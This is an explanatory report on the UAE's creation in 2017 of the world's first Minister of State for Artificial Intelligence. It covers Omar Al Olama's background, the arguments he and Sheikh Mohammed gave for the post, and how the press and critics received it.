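# The UAE's appointment of the first AI minister in 2017 and how it was received

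## What did the UAE create in October 2017, and who got the job?

On 19 October 2017 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) named Omar Sultan Al Olama, a 27-year-old government official, as its Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence (AI). No country had given a minister that title before. The prime minister announced the appointment on Twitter as part of a cabinet reshuffle, three days after announcing a national AI strategy.

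The UAE is a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf, founded in 1971, each with its own hereditary ruler. According to the UAE Government's official portal, the President appoints the prime minister and the other ministers under Article 54 of the constitution. They all answer to him and to the Federal Supreme Council, made up of the seven rulers. The cabinet, the federation's executive branch, meets weekly, deliberates in secret and decides by majority vote. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Vice-President and Ruler of Dubai, has led it since 2006. In 2017 the President was Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and the other leading figure was his brother Sheikh Mohammed bin Zayed, then Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi.

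### Ministers of state, and the happiness precedent

A minister of state in the UAE sits in the cabinet but often doesn't run a full ministry. Some are responsible for one part of a larger field, such as financial affairs or public education, while others have no named subject. In 2017, for example, Sultan Al Jaber's title was simply "Minister of State", and The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, also identified him as chief executive of the oil company Adnoc. In the October 2017 cabinet, 14 of the 31 members had minister of state as their main title.

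Sheikh Mohammed had already appointed ministers of state for unusual subjects. In February 2016 he announced ministers of state for happiness, tolerance and youth, and added "and the Future" to the name of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. Ohood Al Roumi became minister for happiness while remaining director general of the Prime Minister's Office, and Sheikha Lubna Al Qasimi became minister for tolerance. The youth minister, Shamma Al Mazrui, was 22, according to The National's *New UAE Cabinet announced*, which called the changes the biggest shake-up in the federal government's history.

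*Ministers of the future government take the oath* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2016) gives the official reasoning for the new cabinet, which had "fewer Ministries but more Ministers". The government planned to outsource most of its services to private companies, while ministers kept strategic and regulatory roles. A minister could therefore be responsible for a subject without running a large department, and the AI post later followed this model.

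Foreign coverage was less respectful. *This Country Just Appointed a Minister Of Happiness* (Chew, 2016) repeated a remark that Nicholas McGeehan of Human Rights Watch had made to the New York Times, that a happiness ministry sounded "sort of Orwellian and sinister" in a surveillance state. Commentators later compared the AI post with these three. All three survived the 2017 reshuffle, and the happiness post gained "wellbeing" in its title.

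### From Centennial 2071 to the reshuffle

The 2017 changes were based on UAE Centennial 2071, a plan to make the UAE the best country in the world by the federation's hundredth year. The plan grew out of a lecture by Sheikh Mohammed bin Zayed, and Sheikh Mohammed launched it at a cabinet meeting on 22 March 2017 (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs the Cabinet's meeting and launches Emirates Millennium 2071*, 2017). The UAE Cabinet's *UAE Centennial Plan 2071* describes it as a five-decade roadmap for government work to promote the country's "reputation and soft power". The plan also calls for less dependence on oil revenue and more teaching of advanced information technology and engineering. The government had therefore declared that improving the country's image abroad was an aim of the programme that included the AI post before anyone outside the government suggested it.

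The government followed with its 2017 AI strategy, which it presented as a major initiative under the Centennial. It was mostly a plan for public services. Sheikh Mohammed called AI "the new wave after the Smart Government", the programme that had offered government services round the clock since 2013. The UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* gives a short aim for each of nine sectors: transport, health, space, renewable energy, water, technology, education, environment and traffic. For example, AI should reduce accidents and operating costs in transport, reduce chronic and dangerous diseases in health, and increase the rate of forestation in the environment. More broadly, the strategy aimed to make the UAE first in the world for AI investment across various sectors.

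The strategy also had five themes, which read more like a work plan:

- form a UAE AI Council;
- run workshops, programmes and visits to government bodies;
- train officials and technical staff;
- deliver all services through AI, and integrate it fully into medical and security services;
- launch a "leadership strategy" and issue a law on the safe use of AI.

The portal gives no budget or deadline for any of this. Accounts of the announcement differ on what its best-known number, 50%, refers to. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes potential savings of 50% from less paperwork and simpler transactions, whereas Gulf News' *Mohammad Bin Rashid launches UAE Artificial Intelligence strategy* applies the 50% to the annual costs of traffic. Gulf News adds an AI Consultative Council to the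 fifth theme, but neither account mentions a minister.

Accounts differ on how long after the strategy the reshuffle came. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces UAE Cabinet reshuffle* puts the gap at "just two days". The government portal gives only the month of the strategy's announcement, and the foreign ministry dated its notice Wednesday 18 October. But Khaleej Times' *The UAE seeks to be a major hub for developing AI techniques* (2017) carried almost the same text as the ministry's notice on the evening of Monday 16 October and said Sheikh Mohammed had announced the strategy that day. Gulf News also gives Monday. The ministry must therefore have posted its notice late, and the gap was three days.

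Sheikh Mohammed announced the reshuffle in a series of tweets on 19 October, after consulting Sheikh Mohammed bin Zayed and with the President's approval. It produced the UAE's thirteenth government. Salama, in *Mohammad Bin Rashid reveals reshuffled UAE Cabinet*, counted 31 ministers, including nine women and six newcomers. MEED, a Middle East business publication, counted eight new ministers. Six is correct, because four of the 29 people on the official 2016 list left and six names on the 2017 list are new. MEED's list of new women ministers includes Noora Al Kaabi, who was already in the cabinet and changed jobs.

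Three of the six newcomers received new portfolios. Al Olama got AI, and Mariam Al Muhairi got food security. Sara Al Amiri, 30, got advanced sciences, along with responsibility for the country's council of scientists and its planned mission to Mars. *UAE gets minister for 'Artificial Intelligence'* (Chan, 2017) reproduced the cabinet list alongside the state news agency's account. Only Al Olama's title names his subject there, and the two women are listed just as "Minister of State", although most reports make the three posts look alike.

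Al Olama was sworn in on 31 October, twelve days after the announcement, at Al Mushrif Palace in Abu Dhabi, according to Dubai Protocol's *Ministers sworn in before Mohammed bin Rashid and Mohammed bin Zayed* (2017). The National's photographs of the event show him taking the oath. Some reference works start his term on 20 October, the day after the announcement, but he was minister-designate until the ceremony, so 31 October is the better date for when he took office.

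### What the post consisted of

The UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* (2025) states his official AI duties in one sentence, which says his responsibilities "include enhancing the government performance levels" by investing in AI tools and applying them in various sectors. This makes him a promoter of AI inside the state and does not cover regulating companies, although the government, in its strategy, had promised a law on safe use. The same page adds duties on the digital economy and remote work, which came with a wider title in July 2020.

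In his foreword to the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, the longer strategy that followed the 2017 one, Al Olama wrote that the appointment had brought "a new remit without pre-existing boundaries and constraints". He took over a strategy that was a few days old, rather than the hospitals, laws and budget that a new health minister would inherit.

Many reports nonetheless said he had been given a ministry. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Prime Minister Announces Cabinet Reshuffle* gives the correct title beneath its headline but describes "a new Ministry of State for Artificial Intelligence" in the text. Alzaabi (2025) repeated the error in *UAE's people-centred AI vision delivers lasting dividends*, writing that the UAE was the first nation to establish a "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence". The 2031 strategy describes something smaller,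 an Office of the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, or "AI Office". The office was to broker partnerships, particularly in education and governance, help other ministries use AI in their own projects and policies, and train people. The ministries and agencies that ran hospitals and roads remained responsible for applying AI there.

The minister's office did not oversee the strategy alone. Lexis' *The UAE at the Forefront of the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019) reports that the cabinet formed a council in March 2018 to oversee the integration of AI, much as the first theme of the 2017 strategy had proposed. The 2031 strategy gives oversight of its implementation to a UAE AI and Blockchain Council. Al Olama chairs that council, according to his official biography.

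These official descriptions mention no budget, staff numbers or legal powers for the minister. He may still have had some of these, since a small office can draw on the funds of a larger body. But his influence has to be judged by what other ministries and the councils did, because he had no published power to spend money or compel action.

### Omar Sultan Al Olama before October 2017

Al Olama's background was in planning and management. The UAE Cabinet's profile of him, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, lists a bachelor's degree in business administration from the American University in Dubai and a diploma in project management and excellence from the American University of Sharjah. It also mentions earlier work in finance, telecommunications, private companies and government, including risk analysis and scenario planning. It lists no computer science degree and no AI research.

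He had held government posts close to the prime minister. TahawulTech, a regional technology news site, reported that he had been deputy director of the Future Department for just over a year and had sat on the executive committee of the World Government Summit, the UAE's annual conference on government, since 2014. By October 2017 he was the summit's managing director, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. GovInsider places his department in the Prime Minister's Office, while his official biography places it in the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Future, which includes that office. While there, he also helped draw up UAE Centennial 2071.

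It is less clear how much of the AI strategy was Al Olama's work. Announcing the appointment, Sheikh Mohammed said that "Omar led the World Government Summit and the UAE AI Strategy", and MEED wrote in nearly the same words that it understood this to be so. The biographies claim less. INSEAD's profile, *H.E. Omar Sultan Al Olama*, says that he "worked on developing" the strategy, and the cabinet's biography says that he developed several strategies, including this one. All these accounts seem to come from the government, and none names the other people involved. It is safe to say that he had a substantial part in the strategy he was then appointed to carry out.

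### Was the UAE first?

The government claims two firsts, one of which is that Al Olama was the world's first minister for AI. This is true of his title. Other governments had ministers whose portfolios covered AI as part of science, industry or digital policy, but none had put AI in a minister's title.

The other claim is that the UAE's 2017 AI strategy was the first of its kind in the world. The foreign ministry, the government portal and the cabinet's biography of Al Olama all make this claim, but it is wrong if it means the first national AI strategy. Canada and China both announced theirs months earlier. Canada's federal budget of 22 March 2017 set aside C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, and Global Finance's *Canada* credits the country with the first national AI strategy. China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development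 Plan in July 2017.

The words "of its kind" could exclude Canada's strategy, which was mainly about research institutes and training scientists, since the foreign ministry's text describes the UAE's as the first such strategy "to promote government performance". China's plan is harder to exclude because it covered AI in government services as well as in industry and defence. That same week, Gulf News called the UAE strategy "the first of its kind in the region", a narrower claim that neither Canada's strategy nor China's contradicts.

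Later descriptions add to the confusion by merging the UAE's two strategies. The OECD's *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025) says that the government announced the vision of the 2031 strategy in October 2017, and TahawulTech already used the label "UAE 2031 AI strategy" in its report of the appointment. The government later announced key elements of the fuller document, which has eight objectives, at the World Government Summit in February 2018, and the cabinet had approved it by April 2019. The short list of sectors and themes from 16 October 2017 predates the post of AI minister, but the fuller document is a product of the post, since Al Olama signed its foreword as minister.

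## How did UAE leaders and Al Olama explain the post?

When Sheikh Mohammed announced the post in October 2017, he said what he wanted the UAE to achieve in AI but not why this required a separate minister. Al Olama made most of the arguments for one later, mainly in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn the attention of governments around the world to AI. These arguments show how he came to see the job, but they are weaker evidence of why the UAE created it.

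### Sheikh Mohammed's reasons in October 2017

Sheikh Mohammed mainly presented the post as a way to prepare for AI. In *UAE appoints its first-ever Artificial Intelligence Minister*, Verma (2017) quotes him as saying that "the next global wave is artificial intelligence" and that he wanted the UAE to be "more prepared for it". Salama quotes a more ambitious version, which became the official slogan, that the UAE should be "the world's most prepared country for artificial intelligence". In TahawulTech's report, he calls AI "the next major revolution of our times" and aims only for the UAE to be "one of the most advanced countries". The differences may come from translation. He doesn't explain in any of these versions what being prepared would involve or how to measure it.

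He presented the reshuffle as a move towards "future skills, future sciences and future technology", and said the new government would involve young people in leading the country. This helps explain why he chose Al Olama, who was 27, but it applies equally to Sara Al Amiri, the new minister for advanced sciences. In the remarks collected in Gulf News' *UAE looking for a technological leap*, he listed specific tasks for Al Amiri, such as training scientists, but gave only the national goal for Al Olama. According to Salama, he also expected both of them to help with food security, which was Mariam Al Muhairi's portfolio.

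His boldest forecast that day was that advanced technology would create new jobs and "make half of existing jobs redundant within just 10 years", or by October 2027. He gave no basis for the figure in the announcement. He made the forecast while explaining a different post, that of Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, the minister of state for higher education, whose role had just been expanded to include advanced skills. Preparing workers for the change was therefore more Al Falasi's job than Al Olama's. Earlier that week, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) had described a gentler effect in its notice on the 2017 AI strategy, saying AI would support employees and let them focus on creative work.

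### Al Olama's first explanations

Al Olama first spoke publicly as minister on 31 October 2017, hours after taking the oath, at a panel discussion in Abu Dhabi for the Zayed Future Energy Prize, a clean energy award. According to The National, he complained that everyone saw AI as either utopian or dystopian, when AI "as it exists today is very narrow". He said the dangers that the physicist Stephen Hawking had predicted were "still a long time away", and he did not expect the world to "see the negative any time soon".

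Al Olama spent much of the talk on energy. He said the world would need to spend a predicted $23 trillion on energy infrastructure, and that AI could help people use energy more efficiently, distribute it better and find ways to store it. It could also process data that would take scientists a lifetime to examine. He thought AI might "offer the quick win the world needs" on climate change. The audience partly explains these examples. Even so, he used his first message as minister to reassure people about AI, and did not say why it needed a minister.

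Five weeks later, in early December, he gave the post a more specific purpose. He told the Dubai Press Club that the main objective of creating an AI ministry was to draft the laws that would govern AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Minister discusses AI and related misconception at DPC panel discussion*, a press release republished by the education exhibition GESS Dubai. He also took Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings more seriously than he had in October. He said the destruction they feared could happen in the far future, and that people should not neglect the risks of developing AI so quickly. He divided AI into systems that analyse, systems that produce information, and systems that teach themselves and run everything on their own. He considered the self-teaching systems the most dangerous, though they were still at an early stage.

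The press release paraphrases Al Olama in rough English, so his exact words are uncertain. But the purpose he described fits the 2017 AI strategy's promise of a law on safe use, and at least by his account, regulation was part of the job from the start. It was still a small part of what he talked about. Most of the event was about benefits, with predictions that AI would replace oil as the engine of the world economy, raise incomes and diagnose diseases more accurately than the best doctors. He was also calmer about jobs than Sheikh Mohammed had been, and said early adoption would help the UAE avoid the problem.

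In February 2018, Al Olama described his duties more fully to Johnson (2018) in *How the UAE's New Minister of AI Views the Future Of Tech*. He said his job was to develop Emirati talent, attract more from abroad, and spread AI through government in ways that improved people's lives. He was also to encourage a global discussion, including about the signs governments should watch for to avert catastrophic outcomes. He expected the guests at that month's World Government Summit to include Nick Bostrom and Jaan Tallinn, both known for warning about advanced AI.

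Al Olama also gave Johnson one of the few early reasons that applied more to the UAE than to other countries. He said that a country of 40 million people could not produce as much talent as one of 1.4 billion, but that population would matter less if a country could use "digital and artificial talent", such as a single system able to outsmart a thousand Nobel laureates. The UAE, with about ten million residents, had more to gain from this than China or India. This is a good reason for a small, rich state to invest heavily in AI, though the state could do so through its existing ministries.

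Al Olama explained the slogan about preparedness in his foreword to the 2031 AI strategy, which the cabinet had approved by April 2019. He wrote that being the most prepared country meant "proactively changing the world first", not just passing laws in response to change, and that the UAE would "build an AI economy, not wait for one". The UAE Government listed a reputation as an AI destination first among the strategy's eight objectives, and governance and regulation last. The order isn't strictly a ranking, but it fits the foreword's emphasis.

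After the July 2020 reshuffle widened his portfolio, an interviewer asked Al Olama what having an AI minister showed about the UAE. He replied that "this position proves to the world" that the country's leaders believe in AI. City Monitor carried the interview on a page promoting an Abu Dhabi start-up programme. Of all his explanations, this one depends most on the title, because a minister for AI would attract more attention abroad than a large AI budget inside the economy ministry. But the title would signal this belief even if the minister had no power, so the argument supports creating the post without showing that its holder would achieve much.

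### The comparison with energy ministries

Al Olama began arguing more openly for AI ministries in 2023. In March, he spoke at the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference in New Delhi, about the need for a ministry to oversee AI and its effects now that systems such as ChatGPT had arrived (The National, 2023).

In September 2023, TIME asked Al Olama to explain the post in *Omar Al Olama*, an interview for its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He compared AI to energy and telecommunications, in remarks that The National's *Omar Al Olama named on Time list of 100 most influential people* quotes at length. There was no ministry of energy when people burned coal and wood, he said, but governments everywhere created energy ministers once producing and distributing energy became essential. Telecommunications followed the same path, and he believed that AI was "at the same level".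 He gave much the same answer that December when Fortune (2023) asked why the UAE needed an AI minister.

The comparison shows that governments sometimes create ministers for new technologies, but not that an important technology needs its own minister. Britain closed its Department of Energy in 1992 and moved energy into its trade and industry ministry. The UAE did something similar in the same reshuffle that created the AI post, when Sheikh Mohammed added industry to the energy minister's portfolio. Energy and telecommunications ministers also plan physical networks and issue licences, whereas AI is closer to a general tool that hospitals, banks and police forces each use under their own rules.

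The timing also weakens the comparison with energy ministers. Al Olama says countries appointed energy ministers after energy had become essential, but the UAE appointed an AI minister when, by his own description, the technology was still "very narrow". The comparison is therefore a better reason for other countries to appoint AI ministers in 2023 than an explanation of the UAE's decision in 2017. His remark to TIME about not waiting explains that decision better. Arab News quotes him as saying that the UAE's leaders did not want AI to arrive "as a by-product of other people's decisions". He likewise told Al-Monitor, a Middle East news site, that the UAE should "take the lead" in AI rather than "wait and be followers".

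Al Olama made a stronger argument in the TIME interview, though it received less attention. Connector's *UAE Minister Omar Al Olama Makes It To Time List* quotes him as saying that a government needs someone who sees AI across all its work "with a holistic view". A health minister has little reason to notice that the transport ministry is buying a similar system or has already made the same mistake. The argument matches the AI Office's task of helping other ministries use AI. It doesn't show how senior this person should be, since a chief technology officer in the prime minister's office could do the same work. A cabinet seat would help most where ministries disagreed and someone had to argue for AI to their ministers.

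### The printing press

Al Olama's best-known argument is a historical warning he gave at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi on 28 November 2023. He said the Middle East had banned the printing press for 200 years while the rest of the world adopted it. Hetzner (2023), in *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, dates the decision to 1515, under the Ottoman sultan Selim I. Al Olama said calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers wanted to see what the technology did to other societies first. He compared these fears to current worries about unemployment, misinformation and the unknown effects of AI.

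Al Olama was making this argument before the boom in AI chatbots. In a November 2019 speech in Dubai, reported by the Swiss business school IMD, he said that the region was "still paying the price" for refusing the printing press. He told the story again in *Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for Oxford Business Group's 2020 report on Abu Dhabi, and added that the UAE had decided to embrace AI.

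His account oversimplifies the history. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. The Ottoman Empire had no established Muslim press printing in Arabic script until the 1720s, but historians have questioned whether a formal ban caused the delay, or whether there was one at all. Low demand and the skill of the scribes may have mattered as well. The delay is therefore weak evidence about the effects of regulation.

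Even if the story were accurate, it would only be an argument against banning AI, and most countries have avoided a ban without an AI minister. A minister whose job is to draft AI laws could even make a ban more likely. Al Olama's practical advice in the same speech supported his case better. He said governments should train their own officials to regulate well and should "reskill, retool, and retire" workers. Some would learn new jobs, others would get AI tools for their current jobs, and those too old to retrain could retire early. In 2017 Sheikh Mohammed had forecast job losses, and this advice addressed them in more detail than either man did at the time.

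### Regulation before a catastrophe

Less than two months after warning against overregulation, Al Olama argued for regulating AI early, writing in TIME that governments "cannot afford to wait for an AI catastrophe to regulate it". His article, *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), opens with a foreign official's dismissal of his post. He pointed out that governments had often tightened rules only after disasters. The 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife led to standard phrases in air traffic control, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident led to new nuclear safety guidelines. He wrote that an AI disaster could be far larger, and gave the examples of rogue AI paralysing critical infrastructure, deepfakes destroying trust in information, and cyberattacks that kill many people.

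Al Olama wanted rules that governments could change quickly, agree on internationally and keep simple, and he offered Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a model. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. Al Olama concluded from this that an AI able to treat only one of two critically ill patients would leave the choice to a human. But the law doesn't imply this, because one patient goes untreated whoever chooses. Lawmakers would have to write a separate rule that humans make such decisions, and additions like this tend to turn simple principles into longer documents.

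His examples from aviation and nuclear power favour specialists, since generalist officials could not have written those rules. However, those specialists worked in technical agencies and international bodies. Al Olama wrote that no nation could cope with AI alone, and he had already called for a "global treaty" in 2023, as Arab News reported. A country needs someone competent to negotiate such a treaty, and a dedicated minister is one option. At Davos in the same week as the essay, he said that officials must first understand AI and that some were "approaching this with ignorance", according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. Together, these statements make a reasonable case for a permanent office that builds expertise before a crisis, but they don't show that a minister must lead it.

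### From reassurance to oversight

By January 2024, Al Olama's emphasis had changed. In his first remarks as minister, he had said that the world would not see the negative side of AI soon. In the TIME essay, he called the potential for harm "colossal". He also said he had spent "a third of his life regulating emerging technology". However, his six years as minister were less than a fifth of his life, and the official account of his duties was about promoting AI.

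Most of the change seems to have come after 2020, when Al Olama was still saying that many obstacles would prevent superintelligence "any time soon". He continued to support AI adoption, and he had talked about laws and catastrophic outcomes within months of taking office. But the dangers he now stressed, such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, were more immediate than those he had placed in the distant future in 2017. In July 2026 he told the United Nations that the world could avoid "tyrannical AI" and should prioritize access to the technology (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

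According to Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026), Al Olama described the UAE's position in October 2026 as "cautious optimism". He said the country would not slow AI down, but that AI companies should be accountable under rules that were proactive without being restrictive. A week later, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Omar Al Olama* the minister's view that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight before it gains broader powers to make decisions. The same day, Christou (2026) reported in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* that Al Olama had called on the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons.

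## How was the appointment received, and were the skeptics right?

Most coverage in late 2017 was short and friendly. Reporters liked the novelty of the title and the minister's age, and few asked what powers he would have. Published criticism of the post from that year is scarce, and the sharpest remark about the post comes from Al Olama, who repeated it six years later.

### The press in late 2017

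Many outlets published little more than the prime minister's tweets. Al Arabiya's *UAE says to announce government reshuffle* (2017) gave Al Olama's name, age and title and the slogan about preparedness before covering the other appointments. GovInsider opened with the "world's first" claim. Arabian Business' *UAE appoints first Minister for Artificial Intelligence* linked the post to the country's plan to build homes on Mars by 2117. The Jerusalem Post's *Minister for AI appointed in the UAE*, a neutral blog item, consists almost entirely of official statements.

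Other reports treated the post as a curiosity. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, called it "another unorthodox step" after the minister of happiness. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune (2017) ran a near copy of RT's text, including its mistake of calling the UAE a "Gulf Kingdom". It added that Dubai had a robot policeman and that Abu Dhabi's police planned to wear smart glasses that would scan the faces in a crowd for wanted people. It also reprinted Sheikh Mohammed's Arabic tweet, in which he said that the UAE wants to be the most prepared country for AI. The milder "more prepared" in some English reports is a mistranslation.

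Pulse Nigeria's *Meet the world's first minister of artificial intelligence* had an amused and envious tone. Its writer had thought the minister of happiness "too extra", and joked that if Emiratis weren't happy about the AI post, the Ministry of Happiness would fix that. But the writer also took the post as a sign that the UAE was planning for its children while Nigeria was still trying to finish a steelworks.

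Several of the approving pieces came from organisations with UAE ties. The World Economic Forum's *7 amazing facts about the United Arab Emirates* listed the AI minister first, ahead of flying taxis and robot police. The Forum published it around the time of a meeting of 700 experts that it held in the UAE with the government's help. The article says that all six new ministers were there to make the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" a reality, although one of them was the minister for community development. Futurism's *Dubai Just Appointed a “State Minister for Artificial Intelligence”* ends by disclosing that the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, sponsors the site. According to INSEAD, Al Olama has been a trustee and deputy managing director of that foundation, though he may not yet have held those posts in October 2017.

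Business Insider published a longer article by Dom Galeon in December. According to the summary in MOST Resource's *UAE Announces The World’s First Minister Of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the UAE hoped the ministerial post would encourage other countries to take AI more seriously. Galeon quoted Al Olama as saying that AI "is not negative or positive" and that its effects depend on how people use it.

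The UAE's own press was favourable too. *Artificial intelligence and the role of Government*, an opinion piece in The National, praised the government for making AI a priority. It contrasted the fears of people such as Hawking and Musk with the view of the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who denied that computers threatened humanity's existence. The writer concluded that the government should be prudent, and that the new minister "must rely on high-level experts" to assess new systems and protect the public.

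Four and a half years after the appointment, an Agence France-Presse interview in the Taipei Times (2022) still introduced Al Olama as the "world's first" AI minister. By then he was stressing "quality of life" and a "responsible" rollout of AI as well as economic gains.

### Halaweh's case for the post

The fullest early defence of the appointment was *Artificial Intelligence Government (Gov. 3.0)* (Halaweh, 2018), a four-page opinion article by a Dubai academic in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. It described the AI post as the start of a third generation of digital government. The first put services online, the second moved them to mobile phones, and in the third, AI systems would provide them. Halaweh thought the name mattered. Many countries had ministries of information technology, but by choosing "AI" the UAE had sent "a clear message" about which technology its services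 would depend on.

Halaweh expected three kinds of benefit. The first was economic. Online and mobile services had mainly created work for software companies, but robots and other AI systems would also need hardware, and the government would be a large customer. The second was in education. He had found that only one of the UAE's roughly 76 licensed universities, the British University in Dubai, offered a specialised AI degree, and that most computing students took at most one introductory AI course. He expected government demand to push universities to offer more, with foreign experts filling the jobs until enough Emiratis had trained. The third was greater happiness, as services became faster, cheaper and available at all hours.

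He set AI's harms aside at the start, saying other researchers had covered them thoroughly. This is fair for a short article but weakens his argument about happiness. He wrote that AI would eliminate the errors and bias of human officials because the systems "only work as they were designed". But systems that learn from past decisions can learn the bias in those decisions, and a designer may not notice. He also listed AI projects that the UAE had started before it had an AI minister, including a robot police officer, a customer service robot at Dubai's water and electricity authority and an international robotics prize. These projects show that the government was serious about AI, but also that it could start them without a minister.

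Halaweh wanted the post to survive future changes of government, and he recommended that the minister press universities for new courses and train specialists in AI law and policy. He also predicted that other countries "might also establish an AI Ministry" once they saw how important AI was.

### A young minister for a "hypothetical technology"

Al Olama recounted the best-known objection in a 2024 essay in TIME. At a meeting with another government in 2017, soon after his appointment, a senior official described him as a minister "who is the age of my son", appointed to regulate "a hypothetical technology". The official took this as proof that the UAE's government had too much time and money. Al Olama wrote that he felt indignant that the official equated youth with incompetence, and even more indignant that the official dismissed AI.

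His account is the only source for the remark, and he names neither the official nor the country. He also used it to open an essay arguing that events had proved the official wrong, so he had a reason to remember it as harsher than it was. But the title surprised other people too. Johnson began her interview with him by asking whether a country could actually have a minister of AI.

AI was not hypothetical in 2017. Pulse Nigeria had explained it using examples its readers already used, Google Search and the traffic warnings on Android phones. The official may have meant AI that could match people across most tasks, which did not exist. ChatGPT and its successors have since made the objection that AI was hypothetical look badly wrong. The complaint about wasted time and money is harder to dismiss, because a technology can be real and important without needing its own minister.

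Al Olama's lack of technical training was a better reason for doubt than his age. An older minister with the same business degree would have needed expert advice just as much, as the writer in The National recognized within days of the appointment. Al Olama has now held the post for nine years, and his responsibilities have grown. In July 2020 Sheikh Mohammed added the digital economy and remote work to his portfolio, and in 2023 Al Olama also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office, according to the UAE Cabinet. Sheikh Mohammed clearly doesn't regret the choice, but the promotions are weak evidence of how well Al Olama has done the job, because they came from the man who appointed him.

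### Did the post swell the government?

Two days after the reshuffle, the London news site The New Arab mocked the size of the new cabinet. Its article *Three more ministries added to UAE's mammoth government* (2017) listed the "unorthodox" new posts for AI, food security and advanced sciences alongside those for happiness, tolerance and youth.

The site's links to Qatar may explain the article's tone. Its corporate parent is the Qatari company Fadaat Media Group, according to The Battleground (2026), and the Committee to Protect Journalists (*Al-Araby al-Jadeed*) describes its Arabic sister newspaper as Qatari-funded. In June 2017 the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt had cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it, and the article ends by mentioning Abu Dhabi's leading role in that blockade. Whatever the site's motive, the claim about size is easy to check.

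The cabinet grew by only two ministers, from 29 in 2016 (as counted by Euronews, 2016) to 31 in 2017. That is a lot for a country of about ten million people. Canada had a cabinet of roughly the same size with nearly four times the population. The New Arab therefore had a point about the cabinet as a whole, but one minister with a small office added little to it.

In the July 2020 reshuffle that widened Al Olama's portfolio, the government planned to merge about half of federal authorities with other authorities or ministries, and to replace half of its service centres with digital platforms within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office. It was less willing to cut ministers. The same reshuffle placed three ministers under the Ministry of Economy and kept a separate minister of state for AI and the digital economy.

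### Nation branding and human rights

A more serious charge is that the post was nation branding, a government's effort to improve its country's image abroad. The New Arab's article cites unnamed experts who said the UAE's mission to Mars was about the country's standing, but it makes no such claim about the AI minister.

Critics objected to other UAE government posts and events on human rights grounds, but direct criticism of the AI post on these grounds in 2017 is hard to find. Americans for Democracy and Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB), a campaign group, asked in *UAE’s New Ministry of Happiness* (2016) whether the happiness and tolerance posts would do anything about the country's worsening rights record. It quoted Carol Graham of the Brookings Institution, who warned that happiness ministries can be a "diversion". Human Rights Watch (2018) accused the UAE of using a World Tolerance Summit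 as public relations to give "a sheen of respectability to its authoritarian government". *UAE*, an opinion piece in Middle East Eye, ridiculed the official happiness programme in a country known for suppressing rights.

The charge would have been partly right, since the Centennial plan's stated aims included improving the country's reputation. The appointment also brought the UAE favourable attention from outlets that would not normally cover a government technology plan. Dubai's tourism agency helped to spread the news. *UAE appoints world's first Minister for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published on the hotel industry site 4Hoteliers three months after the event, credits the Dubai Corporation of Tourism & Commerce Marketing as its source. MOST Resource, which collects stories about Muslims for Hollywood writers, summarised the Business Insider article.

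A post can improve a country's image and also do useful work, so evidence of branding doesn't show that the job was empty. Critics had seen the happiness post as a distraction from repression, but AI could make repression easier. In its 2017 AI strategy, the government promised to integrate AI fully into security services, and The Express Tribune reported the face-scanning glasses in the same article as the appointment without commenting on the risk. In January 2018, Dubai's police launched Oyoon, a surveillance programme that uses cameras and facial recognition. Skeptics in 2017 could have asked whether the new minister would restrain such uses or promote them, and his official duties suggested he would promote them.

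### What the UAE built, and who built it

The fairest challenge to the post came from Simmons & Simmons, a law firm that admired it. Its *AI and Ethics in the UAE* (2019) called Al Olama's mandate "exciting and progressive" and praised him for setting targets with dates, such as one for the number of expert coders the country would train. But the firm asked whether the UAE could become more than "ambitious" and "visionary", and whether a series of state-led pilot projects, each hailed as a first, would be enough. It thought credibility would depend on law and regulation.

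It gave an example from Dubai, where the schools regulator was working with a start-up, Nexquare, to predict which students might drop out, how employable graduates would be and which teachers would succeed. The data included students' family circumstances and behaviour. Such a system could rate poorer students lower because students like them had done worse in the past, the kind of bias Halaweh expected AI to remove. A law firm has a commercial interest in more regulation, but the example was real and the problem was well known.

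The clearest product of Al Olama's office is the 2031 AI strategy, in which the UAE government says AI could add up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in growth. The strategy answers the complaint that the minister had nothing to do, but a plan can't show results, and it would be hard to tell how much of any growth was due to AI.

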